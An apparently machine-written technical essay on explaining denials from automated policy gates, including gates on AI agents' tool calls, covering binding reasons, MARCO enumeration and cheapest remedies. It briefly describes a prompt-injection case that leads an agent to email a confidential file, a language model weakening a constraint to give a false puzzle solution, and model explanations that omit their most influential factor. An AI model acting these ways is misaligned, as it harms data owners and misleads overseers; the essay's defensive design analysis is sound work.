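# Explaining automated refusals: the reasons for a denial, the smallest change that would be admitted, and compliance in form only

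## Gates, contracts and what counts as a reason for refusal

An automated gate is a program that allows or denies each request before it takes effect. Organisations place gates in front of payments, medical records, cloud servers and public benefits, and lately in front of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When a gate denies a request, whoever made it usually wants to know why, and what to change. Answering well takes some logic, because several rules may block the request at once, and the others may be harder to satisfy than the first one the gate reports. Explaining a denial also carries a risk, because a requester who learns exactly what the checks test can alter a request until it passes all of them and still defeats their purpose.

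### Where a gate sits

A gate checks a proposed action before it is executed. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use the term "candidate action" for a step that an AI agent is about to take and that a monitor can still block. In their running example, an agent reads a vendor's document with a malicious instruction hidden in it, opens a confidential file, then tries to send an email to an outside address. The same call is harmless when the email's text comes from a public document, so the gate can't rely on the tool's name alone and has to judge the call together with what led up to it.

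Cloud services make the same kind of decision whenever someone tries to read a file or start a server. Cedar, a language and engine for access policies, evaluates whether a principal (the person or program asking) may take a particular action on a particular resource in a particular context. Benefit applications move more slowly and the requester is a person, but the structure is similar. A program checks income, residence and household size against the rules before the office pays anything, and the law often requires the office to give reasons for a refusal.

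*Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft from the standards body OASIS, splits the gate into three parts. A decision point evaluates the policy, an enforcement point submits the request and carries out the answer, and an information point supplies the facts. The split helps when a refusal looks wrong, because the fault may lie in a rule or in the records the gate relied on, and different people have to fix each.

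A gate's reliability is limited by where it sits and what facts it uses. Palumbo and colleagues make their guarantee depend on two conditions: complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action goes through the monitor before it has any effect outside, and faithful observation, meaning that the facts the policy uses describe what really happened. To meet the second condition, a careful builder relies on trusted evidence, which the gate obtains from systems the requester cannot write to. For example, an agent's message that the manager has approved an order is only a claim, but an entry in the company's approval system is evidence, provided that the agent cannot make such entries itself.

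### Contracts and clauses

The gate checks each request against a contract, which lists the conditions the request must meet in a form a program can evaluate. Each condition is called a clause and is a permit, a requirement or a prohibition. A permit places the request in a class of authorised actions, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks the request outright.

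"Contract" has an older meaning in software. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) starts from Design by Contract, a method in which each component of a program declares what must hold before it runs (its preconditions), what will hold afterwards (its postconditions) and what stays true throughout (its invariants). One component's postcondition then supplies the next one's precondition. The paper's contracts for AI agents contain preconditions on the starting state, invariants, policies on matters such as spending, and recovery steps for milder breaches. A clause at a gate is closest to a precondition, because the gate tests it on one request before the action.

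Some clauses cover more than a single request. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent under clauses that must hold at every instant. Commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros including fees, the passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A 900-euro booking is allowed at the start of the job but breaches the budget clause once the agent has committed 1,200 euros. Earlier actions are then part of the reason for the refusal, and the requester may no longer be able to undo them.

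An assume-guarantee contract shares the name but is a different thing. It is a pair (A, G) of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee, and a component satisfies it if G holds in every state of the environment where A holds (A ⇒ G). *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) illustrates this with two wind turbines, one in the wake of the other. The downwind turbine has to produce between 6 and 7 units. With a wind speed of 8, a rotor efficiency of 0.85 and a wake that takes away 30% of the wind, it produces 8 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 4.76. It would reach its target if the wake took no more than 2/17 of the wind, about 12%, but only the upwind turbine can reduce the wake.

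An assume-guarantee contract divides the burden between two components, so a downwind turbine does not violate the contract when its neighbour breaks the assumption. A gate's contract puts the whole burden on the request. If the approval system loses a manager's approval, the order still fails the approval clause, even if the agent that placed it did nothing wrong.

### The purchase request

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent order office equipment. The agent submits an order for 12 monitors at $450 each, $5,400 in all. Three clauses of the contract bear on it:

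- Clause 1: an order over $5,000 needs a manager's approval.
- Clause 2: the supplier must be on the approved list or have passed a security review.
- Clause 3: an order over $3,000 needs two quotes.

No manager has approved the order. The supplier is not on the list and has not passed a review. The agent has one quote. All three clauses are requirements. The agent does hold a general permit to order office equipment, no prohibition applies, and the gate can read every fact it needs.

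| Clause | Condition that the gate evaluates | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total is at most $5,000, or a manager has approved | $5,400, no approval | Fails |
| 2 | Supplier is on the list, or has passed a review | Neither | Fails |
| 3 | Total is at most $3,000, or there are at least two quotes | $5,400, one quote | Fails |

Written this way, each clause is an "or". An order meets clause 1 if it is small or has an approval, and fails it only when both are missing.

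### The admission rule

Gates need a rule for turning many clauses into one answer. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, which presents a gate for agents' tool calls with policies written in the proof language Lean, state the usual one as a formula. Let *c* be the request together with the facts about it, and let *P*, *R* and *F* be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it. Then

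$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p \in P} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r \in R} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

In words, the gate admits a request when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and the evaluation runs without error. The formula also covers requests that nobody anticipated when writing the contract. If no permit applies, the first term is an "or" over nothing, which is false by convention, so the gate denies the request by default. If no requirement applies, the second term is an "and" over nothing, which is true by convention.

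Permits and requirements therefore give different reasons for refusal. A single failed requirement is enough for a refusal, and in the monitors' case three failed. A failed permit is not a reason for refusal if another permit holds. Lack of a permit is a reason only when every permit fails or none exists.

That last case is awkward to explain because there is no rule to cite. *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes an explicit denial, where a policy contains a Deny statement for the action, from an implicit one, where no Deny or Allow statement applies. In the error message, the customer reads either that a policy of a certain type contains an explicit deny or that no policy of that type allows the action. Cedar returns a list of the policies that determined its decision, and the list is empty when it denies for lack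 of a permit. To explain such a denial, a gate has to describe the permit that would have been needed.

The formula is one of several ways to combine clauses. OASIS lists deny-overrides, where a single Deny refuses the request regardless of the other rules; permit-overrides, where a single Permit allows it regardless of the other rules; and first-applicable, where the first rule in the list that applies to the request decides. The choice changes the reasons as well as the answer. If the company had written its three clauses as deny rules and combined them using permit-overrides, the agent's general permit would have allowed the order, and there would be no refusal to explain. Under first-applicable, the reason depends on the order in which the rules are listed.

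Some designs have no permits and reject a request on any violation. Ciliberto and colleagues let an agent take any action that keeps all the clauses true. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat one violation of a hard constraint as a breach of contract, but tolerate a violation of a soft constraint if the agent recovers within a set window. Rejection on any violation agrees with deny-overrides on the monitors, but the two differ on a request that no clause mentions. Rejection on any violation allows the request, while deny-overrides needs a default. Palumbo and colleagues let each deployment set the default, so the same engine can allow everything except listed dangers or deny everything except listed permissions. Cedar always denies by default. Its documentation gives a reason that also applies to explanation, which is that readers only need to understand what is written in each permit, without considering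 what it omits.

### Failing closed

A clause sometimes cannot be evaluated as true or false, for example because a register is offline, a field is missing, or an amount arrives as text. The error-free term in the formula makes the gate fail closed, meaning that such an error leads to a denial.

Sankar and colleagues distinguish an error from a condition that evaluates to false, which matters when a condition is negated. Suppose that the company also prohibited orders from suppliers under sanctions, and that the sanctions register were offline. An evaluator that treated the failed lookup as "false" would conclude that the supplier is free of sanctions and let the order pass. However, a gate that requires every part to evaluate without error can refuse an order even when the missing information would make no difference to a clause. If the approved list were offline and the supplier had passed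 a security review, clause 2 would hold whatever the list contained, but the gate would still refuse the order.

Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a database query language in which any fact that the system cannot derive counts as false. A missing record can therefore make the gate refuse too much or allow too much, depending on the rule. If a rule denies a protected call unless an approval exists, losing the record of the approval makes the gate refuse a call that it should have allowed. But when a rule denies outgoing emails that draw on untrusted text, the gate lets such an email through if the record of that connection is missing. They therefore prefer to record too many connections between events rather than too few, and accept some extra blocking.

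OASIS lets whoever writes the policy decide how to handle a missing value. Its decision point can return NotApplicable and Indeterminate as well as Permit and Deny, and a setting on each attribute determines whether a missing value yields Indeterminate or an empty collection. The default is an empty collection, so unless someone has changed the setting, the decision point treats a request whose approval field never arrived the same as one that no manager approved.

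Cedar does the opposite and skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. Its documentation argues that otherwise an application that worked well with 100 policies might start to deny every request because of a mistake in the 101st. Skipping is still the only mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, where a comment notes that the developers debated others. The argument has some force for a large service where many people write policies. But while skipping a faulty permit can at worst cause a needless denial, skipping a faulty prohibition can admit the request it was written to stop. Cedar returns the identifiers of the faulty policies with its decision, so an application can refuse whenever there are any, which seems better for a gate that spends money.

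The draft Agent Policy Specification's *Enforcement Contract*, a set of obligations for software that enforces policies on AI agents, makes denial the default when the software fails to evaluate a policy, but lets an operator configure the opposite. The software must also return a different error for such a failure than for an ordinary denial. The distinction affects how the agent should respond. If the order fails clause 2, the supplier needs a review or a place on the list. If the gate cannot evaluate clause 2, the agent learns nothing about its order, and the sensible response is to wait or to alert whoever runs the register. If the gate reported an unreachable list as "supplier not on the list", the agent might set off a security review of a firm that the company approved years ago.

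Clauses also go unevaluated in normal operation, because the same specification has the software stop at the first denial and skip the remaining policies, except those that only keep records. A gate that checked the three clauses in order would stop at clause 1, and the agent could conclude nothing about the other two.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the agent attaches a proof that its action keeps the contract, and the gate runs the action only if the proof is correct. In their view, the advantage is that a clause can be any precise statement, even one too complex for a program to decide on the spot. A rejection shows that the proof failed, but not whether the action would have broken a clause or the agent wrote a faulty proof for an action that would have kept the contract.

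### Four things a refusal can offer

The least a gate can return is a bare no, which reports only that the order did not go through. In one of AWS's examples, a user tries to view a resource's details in the management console, learns only that he is not authorised, and has to ask his administrator. The Agent Policy Specification calls for a human-readable reason with each denial but permits omitting it when the denial is security-sensitive, so a bare no is sometimes deliberate.

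A refusal that names the failed clause is more useful. For the monitors, it could name clause 1, the missing approval. AWS has moved towards this in steps. Its messages have included the type of policy behind a denial since 2021, and in January AWS (2026) announced that they would also include the policy's identifier if the request comes from the same account or organisation. As AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains, the message contains none of the policy's content, so a user who lacks permission to open the policy must take the identifier to someone who can. When several types of policy deny a request, AWS includes only one of them in the message, and its instructions advise repeating the process if another denial follows. If the purchasing agent's refusals worked this way, it would get its approval, try again and be refused under clause 2, then arrange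 a review, try again and be refused under clause 3.

A gate can spare the agent those rounds by returning all the binding reasons. A binding reason is a smallest set of facts that keeps the request denied whatever else changes, along with the clause those facts fail. The purchase has one under each clause: an order this large has no approval, the supplier is neither listed nor reviewed, and an order this large has only one quote.

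"Binding" has its optimisation sense here, not its legal one. If a factory's best production plan uses all 40 of its machine hours but only 30 of its 50 tonnes of steel, machine time is a binding constraint and steel is slack. More machine time might allow a better plan, but more steel would change nothing. If the agent had collected two quotes, clause 3 would also be slack. It would still apply to the order, but relaxing it would make no difference. The comparison is imperfect because an extra machine hour may help immediately, while an approval for the monitors would leave the order refused as long as the other two reasons remained.

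Finally, a refusal can offer a remedy, a change that would get the request admitted. Reinecke and Schupp argue that a component needs more than a verdict to act on a message from another component. The message from their downwind turbine contains the whole range of wakes under which the turbine would reach its target. For the purchase, one remedy is a manager's approval, a security review of the supplier and a second quote. The agent could not have worked out this remedy from the binding reasons alone, because clause 2 can be met in two ways, and choosing between them takes some knowledge of how long a review lasts and how a supplier gets on the list. A change can also satisfy a clause without being a remedy for this request. Eleven monitors would cost $4,950 and need no approval, and six would cost $2,700 and need neither approval nor a second quote, but the company asked for twelve.

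## Finding every reason for a refusal

A gate usually keeps an evaluation log, which lists the clauses it tested on a request and the result of each. The log can omit some of the reasons for a refusal and include facts that had nothing to do with it, so it may be a poor explanation.

Many engines stop at the first clause that settles the answer, so they miss other reasons for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines a synthetic gate for AI agents' tool calls that tries eight blocking rules in order and applies the first that matches. The gate blocks 67,876 possible combinations of facts, and 24,308 of them (about 36%) have two or more separate reasons. In a sample of 100 such cases, the rules against writing to unknown domains and against bulk financial exports by interns never matched first, so a log of first matches would have contained neither rule.

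The log contains even less information when a permit is missing, because there is no failed clause to name. When Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on simulated customer-service tasks, it stopped 1,702 calls, 534 of which had no permit for the tool. Nearly all of these came from agents of a telecom company trying to operate the customer's own phone.

A log can also include details that made no difference to the refusal. Suppose the company's gate checked in turn whether an order exceeds $3,000, whether the supplier has passed a review and whether it is on the list, and denied the monitors after the third check. The log would include the total, although a $500 order from the same supplier would fail too. Decision trees also check conditions in sequence, and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites evidence that the explanations people read off them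 can be arbitrarily redundant.

### What makes a reason binding

The formal definition uses the gate's decisions and ignores how the gate reaches them. Let *F* be the set of facts, *x* their values in the refused request, and *D* the function that gives the gate's decision for any combination of values. Arunkumar V calls a set of facts *S* sufficient if fixing those facts at their actual values forces a denial:

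$$S \subseteq F \text{ is sufficient at } x \iff D(y) = \text{deny for every } y \text{ with } y_S = x_S$$

A binding reason is a sufficient set of facts that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed. It is "smallest" only in that sense, so one binding reason for a refusal may contain a single fact while another contains five. Since the definition does not mention clauses, it also covers refusals caused by a missing permit. For the telecom agent's call, {tool} is a binding reason, because the gate denies that tool whatever the other facts are.

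In research on explaining classifiers, an abductive explanation, or minimal sufficient reason, is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision, such as a refusal. Marques-Silva describes it as an answer to "Why?" and pairs it with the contrastive explanation, which answers "Why not?" with a set of facts whose change could alter the outcome. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) explains that each kind can be derived from the other. This duality is useful for computing remedies.

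The counterpart for constraints is the minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) defines it as a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but could if any one were removed. A builder can put a refusal in this form by assuming that the gate admits the order, then adding one statement for each fact, such as "the total is $5,400" or "no manager has approved". These statements contradict the assumption, and each minimal subset that still does so is a binding reason. The builder can therefore use existing constraint solvers to find the reasons.

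Some facts describe what the requester is asking for, so changing them means asking for something else. Arunkumar V treats these goal facts as fixed, removes them from each reason, and keeps the minimal sets that remain. If the company counts the total as part of what it wants, the approval clause gives the reason {approval} instead of {total, approval}.

### Deletion filtering

Deletion filtering is the simplest way to find one binding reason. It starts with every fact fixed at its actual value. It then frees one fact at a time, letting it take any value, and checks whether the gate would still deny every resulting request. If so, the fact stays free. If the gate would admit any of those requests, the filter fixes the fact again. The facts still fixed after one pass form a binding reason.

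The monitors involve five facts. The total matters only through three bands (up to $3,000, up to $5,000, and above), and the others are yes-or-no questions, with quotes counting as "at least two" or "fewer". That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, few enough to check exhaustively. Here the filter frees the facts in the order total, approval, supplier, review, quotes:

| Check | Fact freed | Facts still fixed | Does the gate always deny? | Outcome |
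|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total | Approval, supplier, review, quotes | Yes, under clause 2 | Total stays free |
| 2 | Approval | Supplier, review, quotes | Yes, under clause 2 | Approval stays free |
| 3 | Supplier | Review, quotes | No, a listed supplier and a $3,000 total would pass | Supplier is fixed again |
| 4 | Review | Supplier, quotes | No, a passed review and a $3,000 total would pass | Review is fixed again |
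| 5 | Quotes | Supplier, review | Yes, under clause 2 | Quotes stay free |

The result is {supplier, review}. If the filter instead tries to free the supplier and review first, then the total, approval and quotes, it returns {total, quotes}, also after five checks. It can free the supplier and the review because the order still fails clause 1. It must fix the total again because a small enough order from a listed supplier would pass. It can free the approval because $5,400 with one quote still fails clause 3, but it has to keep the quotes fixed.

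Neither run had to retry a fact after fixing it again. When the filter fixed the supplier at check 3, it had found an order that would pass with the review and quotes unchanged. Later checks only free more facts, so the same order would still be available if the filter tried freeing the supplier again. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the same procedure for classifiers and concludes that the result is correct and minimal. Any sequence of facts gives a minimal result, though different sequences can give different results, as *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) notes in crediting the procedure to Selman and Levesque (1990).

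When a gate reports only one reason, the order in which it frees facts (lets them take any value) affects which reason it reports, perhaps without its builder noticing. Facts freed earlier tend to drop out of the reason. A builder who wants the reason to contain only facts the requester can change should therefore free the immutable ones first, although some refusals have no such reason.

### Listing all the reasons

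The purchase has three binding reasons: {total, approval}, {supplier, review} and {total, quotes}. Repeating the filter with shuffled orders would probably find all three, but it would also find some of them several times and would not show whether the list is complete.

MARCO, a standard algorithm for this problem, records which sets of facts it has already settled. It repeatedly picks an unexplored set that is as large as possible, as *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) explains. If fixing that set forces a denial, the algorithm shrinks it to a binding reason and rules out every set that contains that reason. If fixing the set still allows an admission, then fixing any of its subsets does too, so the algorithm rules them all out.

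For the monitors, MARCO starts with all five facts and can shrink them to {supplier, review}. The next set must leave out one of those two, so MARCO tries total, approval, supplier and quotes, which can shrink to {total, quotes}. It then shrinks total, approval and supplier to {total, approval}. Four large sets remain, and MARCO tests each and finds that it still allows an admission. No sets are then left to explore, so the list of reasons is complete. MARCO has tested seven sets and used 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 further checks for shrinking, 19 in all. Five facts have 32 subsets, so the reduction is modest here, but it grows with the number of facts.

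To find out how often a full list of reasons is worth compiling, Arunkumar V counted the reasons for refusal exactly in seven rule systems: two sets of example policies for Cedar, two templates for Gatekeeper (which checks the configuration of software before it runs on a cluster), and simplified versions of three US benefit rules.

| Rule system | Denied combinations | With two or more reasons | Share |
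|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, GitHub example | 336 | 16 | 5% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 276 | 56 | 20% |
| Cedar, document sharing | 4,504 | 1,900 | 42% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed repositories | 448 | 192 | 43% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 | 2,176 | 70% |
| Student aid (Title IV) | 3,428 | 3,246 | 95% |
| Public housing (HUD) | 2,292 | 2,204 | 96% |

The counts hold the goal facts fixed and give every combination equal weight, so they do not measure how many real applicants face several reasons for refusal. But they show that under benefit rules, where any one disqualifying condition is enough for a refusal, an explanation could be true but incomplete in many of the combinations.

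The time needed to list every reason depends mainly on how many there are, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of facts. It can also be hard to guarantee a limit on the wait between one reason and the next. *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) cites a method with polynomial delay, meaning that this wait grows at most polynomially with the size of the formula, for Horn formulas, which are built from rules of the form "if A and B, then C". No such method is known for some formulas whose clauses contain at most two conditions each. Finding a reason with the fewest facts is harder in theory than finding one from which no fact can be dropped, according to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018).

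These results need not worry someone with a contract of twenty clauses. Marques-Silva points out that solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables, and that problems that are intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice. Each of Arunkumar V's seven systems has between 576 and 5,376 combinations of facts, so a program can try them all. If a list becomes too long, the gate can stop at a time limit, provided it notifies the requester that there may be more reasons.

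### When reading the clauses is enough

For many contracts, a gate can skip the search. It evaluates every clause, collects the set of facts for each clause that fails, and discards any set that contains another. On the monitors, this shortcut gives the same three reasons as MARCO.

The shortcut is exact when each clause is an "or" of simple conditions, the facts can vary independently, and no change to a fact helps one clause while hurting another. Under those conditions, if every failed clause has at least one free fact, setting all the free facts to their most favourable values satisfies every clause at once, so the denial is not forced. A set of fixed facts therefore forces a denial only if it contains all the facts of some failed clause.

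The last condition would fail if the company added a fourth clause requiring every order to total at least $4,000. The monitor order meets this minimum, so the new clause does not appear among the failures. But an order with one quote would now have to total at most $3,000 under clause 3 and at least $4,000 under clause 4, so {quotes} is a binding reason by itself. The shortcut would still report {total, quotes}, and the agent might waste time trying a smaller order.

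Facts that depend on each other cause a different error. If suppliers joined the approved list only after passing a security review, the missing review alone would force the denial, so the supplier fact in {supplier, review} would be superfluous. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) identifies three problems with methods that ignore such dependencies: superfluous facts, redundant explanations and an exponential number of explanations. It defines explanations that take the dependencies into account. Deletion filtering avoids the error if it checks only combinations of facts that can occur.

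Permits need a separate calculation, because a request lacks a permit only if every permit fails. Suppose the agent had no general permit, but the company let its IT department order screens and let executive assistants order anything under $1,000. If an agent in neither group ordered screens costing $1,000 or more, there would be two reasons it lacked a permit: {department, assistant} and {department, total}. Each reason contains one failed condition from each permit. With three permits that each fail on four different facts, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such reasons, and a description of the three permits would be easier for the reader.

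### Minimal cores as feedback to a language model

Deletion filtering works on constraints as well as facts. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) uses it to help a language model correct its own constraints. The model translates a puzzle, such as a timetable or a seating plan, into a program for a constraint solver. If the solver finds no solution, either the puzzle has none or the model has mistranslated it, and the system cannot tell which from that result alone. It therefore filters the model's constraints, with at most one check for each, and returns a minimal unsatisfiable core, also called a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

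In one puzzle, a roster for six workers over five days, the core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each worker's shifts. The model identified its version of the staffing requirement as stricter than the text, relaxed it, and produced a valid roster on the next attempt.

Sarkar compared this feedback with the solver's plain message on 77 puzzles from seven domains, allowing up to three rounds of repair. Fourteen of the puzzles had no solution. The open-weight model deepseek-v3.2 gave false solutions to 11 of those 14 (79%) when it received the plain message, and to 1 (7%) when it received the core. One of the 14 puzzles was to colour four nodes, all connected to each other, with only three colours. When the model was told only that there was no solution, it weakened the rule that connected nodes must differ and gave two of them the same colour.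 When it received that rule as the core, it identified the rule as correct, kept it unchanged, and reported that the puzzle had no solution.

The second model, gemma4:31b, gave no false solutions with either kind of feedback, and its accuracy was nearly the same (89.6% with the core, 88.3% without). It scored 98.7% when it reasoned step by step without a solver. The weaker model also gave no false solutions when asked for an answer directly, so the loop of bare refusals seems to have caused the false solutions that the core then reduced.

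Some of the improvement may come from an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the puzzle really had no solution, which was included in the feedback with the core but not in the plain message. A core also can't help when the model has forgotten a constraint, because the solver then finds a solution and reports no conflict.

### Contrastive explanation for policy-aware agents

A person may ask why an agent did one thing rather than another. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) answer such questions by forcing the alternative and solving the problem again. Their agent schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. It may violate a policy, but each violation carries a penalty, and it looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. For example, nonconsecutive days off add 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 plus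 the number of nurses missing.

When a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the program adds a constraint that she must not have that day off and runs the solver again. The new schedule carries a penalty for ignoring her wish to start her days off on a Saturday, and the program reports that policy as the reason. Applying the same method to the monitors, with their facts unchanged, would identify every clause that admitting the order violates (1, 2 and 3), but not the separate sets of facts.

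The method does not always establish a binding reason for a refusal, as a question about another nurse, Howard, shows. The solver could not finish searching for the best schedule that gave him a particular day shift, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule found. In that schedule a colleague, Yanni, lost her preferred shift. The explanation included a claim that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish, and a note that other schedules might violate different policies. Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each explanation clear at once, but five wanted more information about Howard's case, and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note.

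### Errors, missing evidence and clauses that a model decides

When the gate cannot read a fact and fails closed, the error itself becomes a binding reason. If the approved list is offline, the gate denies the order whatever the other facts are, so {list unavailable} is sufficient by itself, and a deletion filter may return nothing else. To find the reasons that will remain after the outage, the gate can leave the supplier's status open and look for sets that force a denial whatever the list contains. It would find {total, approval} and {total, quotes}, and the agent could start addressing both while it waited for the list.

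The decision record in Sankar and colleagues' design lists failed requirements, applicable prohibitions, evaluation errors and supporting evidence separately, so that errors are not confused with failed clauses. In the customer-service tests, their gate stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because the software that supplies the facts mishandled the precision of prices. Those callers could not have avoided refusal by improving the merits of their requests.

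When a gate treats missing evidence as "no", the reason it reports is correct about its own records but may be wrong about the company, so it helps to state where each fact came from. Sometimes the fact is missing because of an earlier refusal. In a set of medical tasks, Sankar and colleagues' gate refused to register the patient, and most of the later calls failed because no such patient existed. A useful explanation of any of those failures would have to mention the refused registration.

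The definition is harder to apply to clauses decided by a language model. It assumes that the same facts always produce the same decision, but a model may answer differently on a second run. Suppose the company required a convincing business justification and let a model judge it. The gate could not check every text the agent might have written. It could treat the model's verdict as a single fact and report that the justification failed, but it could not prove which part of the text was responsible.

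A model asked to explain a refusal may leave out the fact that influenced it most. In an experiment with medical exam questions in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, 0.32 against 0.10 for the next fact, yet the model's explanations never mentioned it and often cited facts with much less influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of such explanations is questionable and that one run should not be treated as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the model's answers less accurate. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict what those models would do on altered questions, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

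That makes a model's account a reasonable guess at what to test. The gate can change the fact the model cites, run the clause several times, and check whether the verdict changes. The model's judgement also needs checking against trusted evidence. When Sankar and colleagues had a model look for policy violations in calls that their gate had admitted, the model flagged 18 phone roaming activations, ignoring evidence available to the gate that the lines were abroad.

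## Computing the smallest change that would be admitted

The binding reasons identify what blocks the purchasing agent's order, but the agent still has to decide what to change. It could get an approval, find another supplier, order fewer monitors or combine these steps. Some combinations would still be refused, and others would take far longer than necessary. Since the gate can evaluate any version of the order, it can find the changes it would admit and recommend the smallest.

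### Stating the problem

Some facts have to stay as they are, because they are goal facts or because they are immutable. Let *K* be the set of those facts, *x* the refused request, *y* a changed version of it, and *D* the gate's decision. The cheapest remedy is the solution of

$$\min_{y}\ \text{cost}(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_K = x_K \ \text{ and } \ D(y) = \text{allow}$$

Every change in a minimal remedy is necessary, so the gate would refuse the request again if the requester undid any one of them. This is a weaker standard than being the smallest remedy, because a different remedy may require much less change.

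Arunkumar V traces the idea of explaining a decision by what would have to change to Wachter and colleagues (2018). Ustun and colleagues (2019) and Karimi and colleagues (2022) restricted the change to what a person can act on, which is what "recourse" means in this literature. Most of this work concerns learned classifiers. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give Wachter and colleagues' formulation, which combines the outcome and the cost in one score:

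$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(h(x \oplus \delta),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, \theta(\delta)$$

Here *h* is the classifier, δ the change, *y′* the desired outcome, ℓ a penalty for missing that outcome, θ the effort the change takes, and λ the weight given to that effort. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an admission, and the quickest remedy takes 6 hours. Doing nothing scores 1 and the remedy scores 6λ, so minimizing the score means doing nothing whenever λ is above 1/6. A gate avoids this problem by requiring admission, as in the first formula, instead of weighing it against effort.

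The choice of goal facts can determine whether a denial has an easy remedy. In the Gatekeeper rules on privileged containers, every violation applies only to requests that are not updates, so turning the request into an update would clear all the violations at once. Arunkumar V rules out this change by treating being an update as a goal fact, which must stay fixed. Every denial that has several reasons then takes more than one fix.

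The company has a similar choice with the monitors. If its goal is twelve monitors, the total can still fall. A supplier charging $416 each would bring the order to $4,992, which needs no approval. If the company declared the total itself a goal fact, the gate would exclude that supplier from its search.

### Why a remedy has to meet every reason

The binding reasons determine which facts the agent has to change. Suppose that it may change the facts in some set Δ, none of which is a goal fact or immutable, and that every other fact keeps its value. Some change to Δ gets the order admitted exactly when Δ shares at least one fact with every binding reason. The proof has two halves:

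1. Suppose that Δ misses a reason, such as {supplier, review}. Those two facts then keep their values, which is enough to force a denial whatever else changes. No change to Δ can help.
2. Suppose that no change to Δ helps. The facts outside Δ then force a denial by themselves. Deletion filtering can shrink them to a binding reason, and that reason still lies wholly outside Δ. So Δ misses a reason.

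A hitting set is a set that shares a member with each of several other sets, and this relationship between reasons and remedies is called hitting-set duality. Arunkumar V proves the version with goal facts and credits the general result to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis and later work on explanation by Ignatiev and colleagues.

The three reasons for refusing the monitors are {total, approval}, {supplier, review} and {total, quotes}. Picking one fact from each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four sets remain after discarding every combination that contains another:

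- {total, supplier}
- {total, review}
- {approval, quotes, supplier}
- {approval, quotes, review}

An agent that acts on a single reason will therefore succeed only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. The reason {total, approval} shares the total with {total, quotes} but no fact with {supplier, review}, so the agent would fail. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons could not be resolved by acting on any single reason. The exception was the GitHub example for Cedar, where every reason includes the requester's role, so a new role removes them all.

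Duality identifies the facts to change but not their new values. Changing {total, supplier} gets the order admitted only if the total falls to $3,000 or less, so an order for eleven monitors would still need a second quote.

### Pricing the remedies

To compare the remedies, the company needs a common measure for the changes. Suppose it uses hours of delay and work. An approval takes 1 hour, a second quote 2, a switch to an approved supplier with the same price 3, and a security review 20. Each monitor the company does without counts as 1.5 hours. To get under $3,000, the order has to shrink to six monitors ($2,700). That means giving up six, which counts as 6 × 1.5 = 9 hours.

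| Facts changed | What the agent does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, quotes, supplier | Gets an approval and a second quote, and switches supplier | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Total, supplier | Orders six monitors from an approved supplier | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Approval, quotes, review | Gets an approval, a second quote and a review of the current supplier | 1 + 2 + 20 = 23 |
| Total, review | Orders six monitors and gets the current supplier reviewed | 9 + 20 = 29 |

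The quickest remedy changes three facts and takes 6 hours. A gate that minimized the number of changed facts would recommend six monitors from a new supplier, which takes twice as long and leaves half the desks without a screen. Counting changed facts is a poor substitute for measuring time because it treats a 20-hour review as equal to a one-hour approval.

The table omits one quick option. The agent could order eleven monitors from an approved supplier and get a second quote, which would take 1.5 + 2 + 3 = 6.5 hours. Every part of that change is necessary, but the hitting sets omit it because changing only the total and the supplier would be enough if the total fell further. If an approval took two hours instead of one, the order for eleven would be the quickest remedy, and a gate that compared only the four sets would miss it. The gate can avoid this error by treating "over $5,000" and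 "over $3,000" as separate facts, or by searching over values instead of sets of facts.

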